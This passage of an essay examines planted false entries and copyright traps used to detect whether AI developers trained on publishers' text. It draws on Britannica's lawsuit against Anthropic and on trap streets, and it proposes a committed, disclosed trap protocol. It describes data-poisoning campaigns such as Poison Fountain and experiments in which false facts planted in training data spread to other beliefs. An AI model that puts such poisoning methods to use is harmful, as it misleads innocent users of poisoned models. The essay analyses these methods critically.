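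Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, had run a similar test that August. It registered new web domains that no search engine had indexed and added a file to each with instructions for automated programs to stay out. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and reported that Perplexity described their contents in detail. Perplexity objected that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't the same as crawling the web. The test could show that a program had fetched the pages despite the instructions, but not whether those instructions should apply to a visit on a user's behalf or whether anyone had trained a model on the pages.

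*Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic* (2026), a report from the writing-software company Entangled Text, mentions no planted entry in Britannica's newest case, though Britannica would seem the ideal company to rely on one. Britannica sued Anthropic in federal court in Delaware on December 4, 2026, over training, retrieval and the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. The report describes two kinds of evidence: output from Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 that Britannica considers nearly identical to its articles, and a web search answer that Britannica says copied a list about Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr. Britannica wants the court to order the destruction of any models and training sets built with its nearly 100,000 copyrighted articles.

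Near-verbatim output has an advantage over a trap because it reproduces the owner's wording, which copyright can protect. A long enough match also makes coincidence implausible, but the text may have come from another website that quotes the same article. If the model answered from a web search, the output is evidence of retrieval and doesn't by itself show that Anthropic trained on the page. A copied list of facts might also support a claim, as the street listings did for Nester's, but only if Britannica chose or arranged the items in an original way.

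Britannica also sued Perplexity in 2025 over the use of its content in Perplexity's search answers. Allard School of Law's *Fake facts and copyright traps* (2025), a post on a Canadian law course's blog, argues that copyright traps would not help in that case. It cites *Winkler v. Hendley*, a Canadian decision under which an author who presents a book as history can't later claim that parts of it were fiction. This is a good argument against a claim over facts that Perplexity restated in its own words, but it doesn't defeat a claim over copied sentences, the kind of copying Britannica emphasised.

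A publisher may also have good reasons to leave a trap out of a complaint. Complaints are public, so mentioning an undiscovered trap would expose it, and the developer could remove it from the next model. A trap's absence from a lawsuit is therefore poor evidence about whether the publisher has one. Britannica owns the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, and Kett quotes a former managing editor there about planted words. Kett treats the remark as an admission, but the editor said only that he had "heard the story" of a phony word or two.

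### When the trap doesn't appear

A model that can't repeat a trap may still have trained on the text that contained it. Alexandria's maps are a good example, because the court heard from the competitor's chief draftsman, who had done much of the copying. For the competitor's 1993 atlas of the Philadelphia area, he took about 60% of the information from public maps and most of the rest from Alexandria. Only four of Alexandria's roughly 200 trap streets appeared in the atlas. The draftsman had generally confirmed a street in another source or by driving there before he copied it, and an invented street would fail that check. His later review found some 800 similarities in how the two companies aligned roads or placed symbols.

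After Alexandria sued, the competitor removed every trap street from its printing negatives but left the alignments unchanged. Anyone who tested the next edition for traps would have found none, although much of the copied material was still in it.

A trap can also fail to show up in a model's output when the developer wasn't trying to hide anything. Deduplication or a filter may remove the trap, and a model may not retain one that appeared only a few times in its training data. Some developers also train on text that another model has rewritten, and a rewrite can easily omit an odd detail. The tester may also have planted the trap in a newer edition than the one the developer collected.

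Google's test of Bing shows roughly how often traps can fail even in good conditions. Google's engineers had deliberately fed the planted results to Microsoft's software, yet more than 90 of the 100 never appeared in Bing, and Google didn't know why. If each trap had a 9% chance of appearing, independently of the others, an owner who planted only one would miss the copying 91% of the time. With ten traps, the chance of seeing none would be 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, and getting that chance below 5% would take 32 traps. In practice traps often fail together, for example when one filter removes them all, so even 32 might not be enough.

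How much a negative result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the test was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the developer trained on the text. Let d be the chance that the test would find the trap if it did, and f the chance of a false alarm if it didn't. After a negative result, the probability that the developer trained on the text is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

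Suppose that training on the text was as likely as not beforehand, and that the test gives a false alarm 1% of the time:

| Chance of finding the trap after training on it | Probability of training after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The top row is probably the most realistic for a single entry in a large model. In the copyright trap experiments, a passage that appeared once in its book was almost impossible to tell from one the model had never seen, so d was barely higher than f. A negative result from such a test gives the owner almost no evidence against copying. Nobody knows d for an entry like "esquivalience".

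An owner could estimate d by training an open model on text with similar traps, but the result may not hold for a much larger model. A lawsuit offers a better option, because a court can order a developer to let the owner's experts search its training data, and a rare string or an invented name is easy to search for. The experts should also look for ordinary passages from the same book, since the developer might have filtered out the trap and kept the rest.

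## Whether planting falsehoods can be honest

Experts who find a planted name in a developer's training data have good evidence about where the data came from. But if the name belongs to an invented person or dish, the reference work's owner had to publish something false to get that evidence. A planted item is an honest test if it deceives no reader who relies on the work, does little harm if it spreads, and lets other people check afterwards what the owner planted and how the test turned out.

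The dictionary word "esquivalience" meets only the second condition. A word for shirking is unlikely to hurt anyone, but readers had no warning, and the editors published no plan that outsiders could check later. Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, poses a greater risk of harm, because people with sore eyes might act on it and researchers cited it as real.

### Probes and poison

Data poisoning means planting bad data to make a model worse. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add hidden links to their pages, leading AI companies' crawlers to a stream of faulty code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim, to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an insider who called it a weapon. Others share the goal. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’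 AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

Someone who plants an entry about a made-up pie wants a model to learn one useless fact and otherwise work as before, whereas Poison Fountain succeeds only if the model gets worse. But a well-meant trap can still do harm. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, models trained on documents about one false fact became much more likely to accept other invented things. A single dictionary entry is far less text than those models were trained on, but an owner who publishes thousands of documents about a pie to get a clear signal should take that risk seriously.

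Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares poisoning to past acts of protest and sabotage, including hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Poisoning is wrong for the same reason as the salt, because it can hurt people outside the dispute. Hotel guests drink the salted coffee, and a programmer who gets buggy code from a poisoned model may never have taken anything from anyone's website. Poisoning also differs from Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat, another of the article's examples, because she acted openly, while poisoned data works best when nobody recognises it. Traps also need secrecy, at least for a while, so an honest probe has to include a plan for ending the secrecy.

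### What a dictionary promises

Editors who plant a fake word may be lying even if they mean to fool only copiers, not readers. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Deception* discusses the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, under which people lie if they state something they believe is false in a setting where they guarantee its truth, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. A witness who gives false testimony only to save his own life has still lied, even if he regards the jury's mistaken belief as a side effect. Dictionary editors give much the same guarantee as a witness, so the fake word "esquivalience" was a lie by this definition even if its editors only wanted to catch copiers.

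Wendy Grossman, who tried the word on ChatGPT, made a related complaint in her netwars column. She found fake entries in an authoritative dictionary "peculiarly distasteful" and worse than fake places on a map. Anyone can visit a place to see whether it exists, but every real word was new once, and it is hard to find out when somebody first used it. She would have preferred two fake words that gave each other as their definitions, which would at least make a reader who looked up both suspect a joke.

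A false entry can also reach people who never open the work. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the page through web search, not training. Their users had no reason to know that the page was a test, and a chatbot could just as easily repeat a dictionary's false entry without the warning in its preface.

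Medical researchers have faced a similar problem because some placebo studies work only if patients have false beliefs about their pills. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose "authorized deception", in which volunteers are told before they join that part of the study has been misdescribed, though not which part, and that they will get an explanation at the end. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, thinks this is promising but too vague. Explaining a deception afterwards can't restore people's chance to refuse it, so he wants researchers to name the area in which they may deceive. Poker players, for example, accept bluffing about the cards in a hand, but not hiding an extra card up a sleeve.

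One popular street atlas of Athens comes close to this. Inside the front cover, its publisher warns potential copiers to beware of trap streets. Drivers who read the warning also learn that some streets may be false, but not which ones. Following Um, the publisher could add that every main road and every route to a hospital is accurate.

The parallel with research is imperfect, because volunteers sign a form and many atlas users never look inside the cover. Warnings may also spoil a test. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* objects that people would try to guess which part of a study was false. Some evidence suggests that a mild warning does no damage. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychology students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Those told beforehand that a few experiments use deception had the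 same reported anxiety, pulse and breathing rates as the others. But a developer who wants to remove a trap has a stronger motive to look for it than a student does.

### Who meets hidden text

Cui and colleagues, who invented Heritage Pie, respond to the concern about false information by proposing to hide the fictitious text from regular visitors to the web pages that contain it. They intend it to affect only unauthorised scrapers, "who should not be accessing the data in the first place".

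A web page is a file of text with instructions for displaying it. A browser follows the instructions and doesn't show text marked as hidden, but a program that reads the file directly can get all the text. Several kinds of legitimate users depend on such programs.

- **Search engines.** Most site owners want search engines to crawl their pages. If an engine stores the hidden text, a chatbot that uses the engine may pass the pie on to somebody who asks about Argentine desserts. Google also penalises sites that hide text to manipulate rankings, and might mistake a trap for that.
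- **Screen readers.** These programs read pages aloud to blind people. They normally skip text marked "display: none", the method in an example by Zhang and colleagues. They don't skip text that is merely tiny or the same colour as the background. Cui and colleagues suggest "camouflaged text, in a small footer", which a blind visitor could well hear.
- **Archives.** A web archive usually saves the file as the site sent it. A historian who later extracts the text from thousands of saved pages would find the pie among real recipes, with no sign that it was once hidden.
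- **Licensed users.** A company that pays for an encyclopedia's articles often receives them without the website's display instructions. Unless the publisher removes the trap first, a customer could end up printing it.

An owner can solve some of these problems by marking traps so that screen readers ignore them and by leaving them out of licensed copies. But even if only an unauthorised scraper copied the false entry, innocent people who later used its model would get the false answer. The reply by Cui and colleagues works much better for a meaningless string, because anyone who comes across it learns nothing false.

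Other measures against scrapers raise the same issue. *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) suggests that Google may be feeding false results to automated visitors to deter AI scraping. The false data also reaches services that track websites' search rankings, and the sites they monitor. The web company Cloudflare is more selective. According to *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier on Security, 2025), it sends crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages only after detecting unauthorised crawling. An owner could likewise show a trap only to detected crawlers, so that ordinary visitors would see it only if the system mistook them for crawlers.

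### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who could be misled | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible false entry without a warning | Readers, and users of any model or website that repeats it | Strong if the owner drew the details at random and nobody else repeated them |
| False fact in hidden text | Few visitors, but also users of search engines, archives and models | Much the same, with less risk that people will repeat it |
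| True text in randomly chosen wording | Nobody, if an editor checks every change | Weak for one entry, but can be strong across many |
| Random string | Nobody, though it may puzzle someone | Exact odds, but a filter may catch it and testers usually need the model's probabilities |
| False entry with a public warning | Users of models and websites that drop the warning | Like the first design, but the developer knows to look for it |

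If other sites repeat a planted fact, it misleads more people and, as Zhang and colleagues warned, becomes weaker evidence. Keeping it from spreading therefore often helps prevent harm and get good evidence.

True text can provide surprisingly good evidence. *RepoMark (2025)*, a paper on tracing computer code, describes a method in which the owner makes two slightly different versions of each file, publishes one at random and keeps the other private. The owner then counts how often a model has a lower loss on the published version. A dictionary could do this with two equally accurate definitions of each word. For a model that had no contact with the published versions, each pair is a coin toss, so the chance of the published version winning at least 16 times out of 20 is

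[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%

With thousands of entries, even a model's small preference for the published wording would be detectable. Editors would have to check each change, as with other marks of this kind. However, *STAMP Your Content (2025)*, which describes a related method, reports that most authors in a study found rewordings of their work acceptable.

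Dictionaries also contain example sentences, which nobody takes as reports of real events. The entry for "scoop" could include "The cooper measured the bran with a pewter scoop", with the trade, the contents and the metal chosen at random. A tester could then ask a chatbot about these details, and readers would not be led to believe anything false. How well a model would remember such a sentence is an open question.

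Alternatives like these make a false entry harder to justify. The American Psychological Association allows deception in research only if no effective honest method is feasible and the study's likely value justifies the deception. By that standard, a publisher that mainly wants to detect copying should try distinctive wording first. Researchers who want to know whether a model believes a false claim more readily because a dictionary printed it have a better case, since they can't test this with true statements.

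### Planting one word

Suppose a dictionary publisher and a group of researchers agree on such a study and invent the word "thrannock". They could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose a harmless subject.** A thrannock will be an obsolete scoop. Nobody will take a medicine, sign a contract or choose a road because of it.
2. **List the possible details.** The researchers write 20 believable options each for the scoop's material, the trade that used it, the county and what it measured. That gives 20⁴, or 160,000, possible definitions. The one they publish will be the planted fact, and the other 159,999 will serve as control facts.
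3. **Fix the plan.** They write down the lists, the questions, the models they will test, the scoring rule and the date of the correction. They also write a rule for turning the result of a future public lottery into a number from 1 to 160,000.
4. **Commit to it.** They publish a code that locks the plan without revealing it, and give the plan itself to a custodian, such as a university library.
5. **Draw the definition.** The lottery takes place, and the rule picks a small pewter scoop with which coopers in Rutland measured bran. Outsiders can see the lottery result but not the lists, so they can't work out the definition.
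6. **Publish it with a warning.** Every page for an obsolete tool or container carries a notice that one of the 800 entries of this kind is invented, and the date on which the publisher will name it.
7. **Test the models.** With web search off, the researchers ask each question in 20 fresh conversations and count only the most common answer.
8. **Correct the entry and report the result.** On the promised date the custodian releases the plan, the publisher marks the word as invented, and the researchers publish every answer, whether or not any model knew the word.

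The code in step 4 is a cryptographic commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the message, ρ is a random number and com is the commitment. In this case m is the file that contains the plan. The researchers could put the file and a long random number through a standard hash function, which turns them into a short code, and print the code in a newspaper to fix the date. A good commitment has two properties. It is hiding, which means that the code reveals nothing about the file, and it is binding, which means that nobody can feasibly find a different file that fits the same code. When the custodian releases the file and the random number, anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

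The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the definition. If the researchers had hashed only the finished definition, someone who suspected "thrannock" and knew the lists could hash all 160,000 versions on a laptop, probably in less than a second, and see which one matched.

A commitment shows only that the researchers didn't change the plan later, not that they chose fairly, which is why they lock the lists before the lottery. It also doesn't reveal how many other plans they locked, so a publisher could run 20 tests and open only the commitment for one that succeeded by luck. The custodian should therefore keep a public count of commitments and open all of them. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants (2025)*, which covers marks in a different kind of model, similarly limits its guarantee to a single test fixed in advance, excluding searches through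 many keys or thresholds.

With the warning in step 6, the publisher no longer guarantees every entry for an obsolete tool, so by Carson's definition the false one is arguably not a lie. Readers can trust these entries slightly less, since each now has a 1 in 800 chance of being invented. A developer could avoid the trap by discarding all 800 entries, or try to identify the fake. The notice may do little to stop a model from learning the word, because in the experiments on disclaimers, models still learned plausible claims from documents labelled as false. Learning the word helps the test but could mislead anyone who later asks the model about scoops.

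For scoring, the researchers could require at least three matching details out of four. The chance of that for a model that had no contact with the entry is

(4 × 19 + 1) / 160,000 ≈ 1 in 2,100

because 76 of the possible definitions share exactly three details with the model's answers and one shares all four. A match would be strong evidence that text about the thrannock had reached the model. With only one short entry, a miss is much more likely and would say little. The researchers could improve the odds by publishing articles about thrannocks elsewhere, but those would deceive people who had never seen the notice.

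### When to reveal the word

Once the publisher reveals that the thrannock is fake, the word becomes as poor a test of new models as "esquivalience" is now. An early correction limits the harm but may come before any developer has trained on the entry. Waiting two years would probably allow time for at least one new generation of models, but it would also give other dictionaries time to copy the word. The plan should therefore include conditions for ending the test early. For example, if a historian cites the thrannock in a paper on Rutland coopers, the custodian should reveal it at once, even if the researchers are a month away from testing. The publisher should then keep the page and label the word as invented, so that people who search for it later find the correction.

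The correction won't change models that have already learned the word, so outsiders can still check the result years later by downloading an open model from before the correction and repeating the test with web search off. They can't do this with a commercial chatbot that its owner has withdrawn, so the researchers should save complete conversations and have the custodian run some of the tests independently.

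A publisher could test several generations of models by planting five fake words under separate commitments and revealing one each year. However, anyone who looked up the last word in the first year would not learn that it was fake until the fifth. The notice would have to give the number of fake words still in the dictionary.
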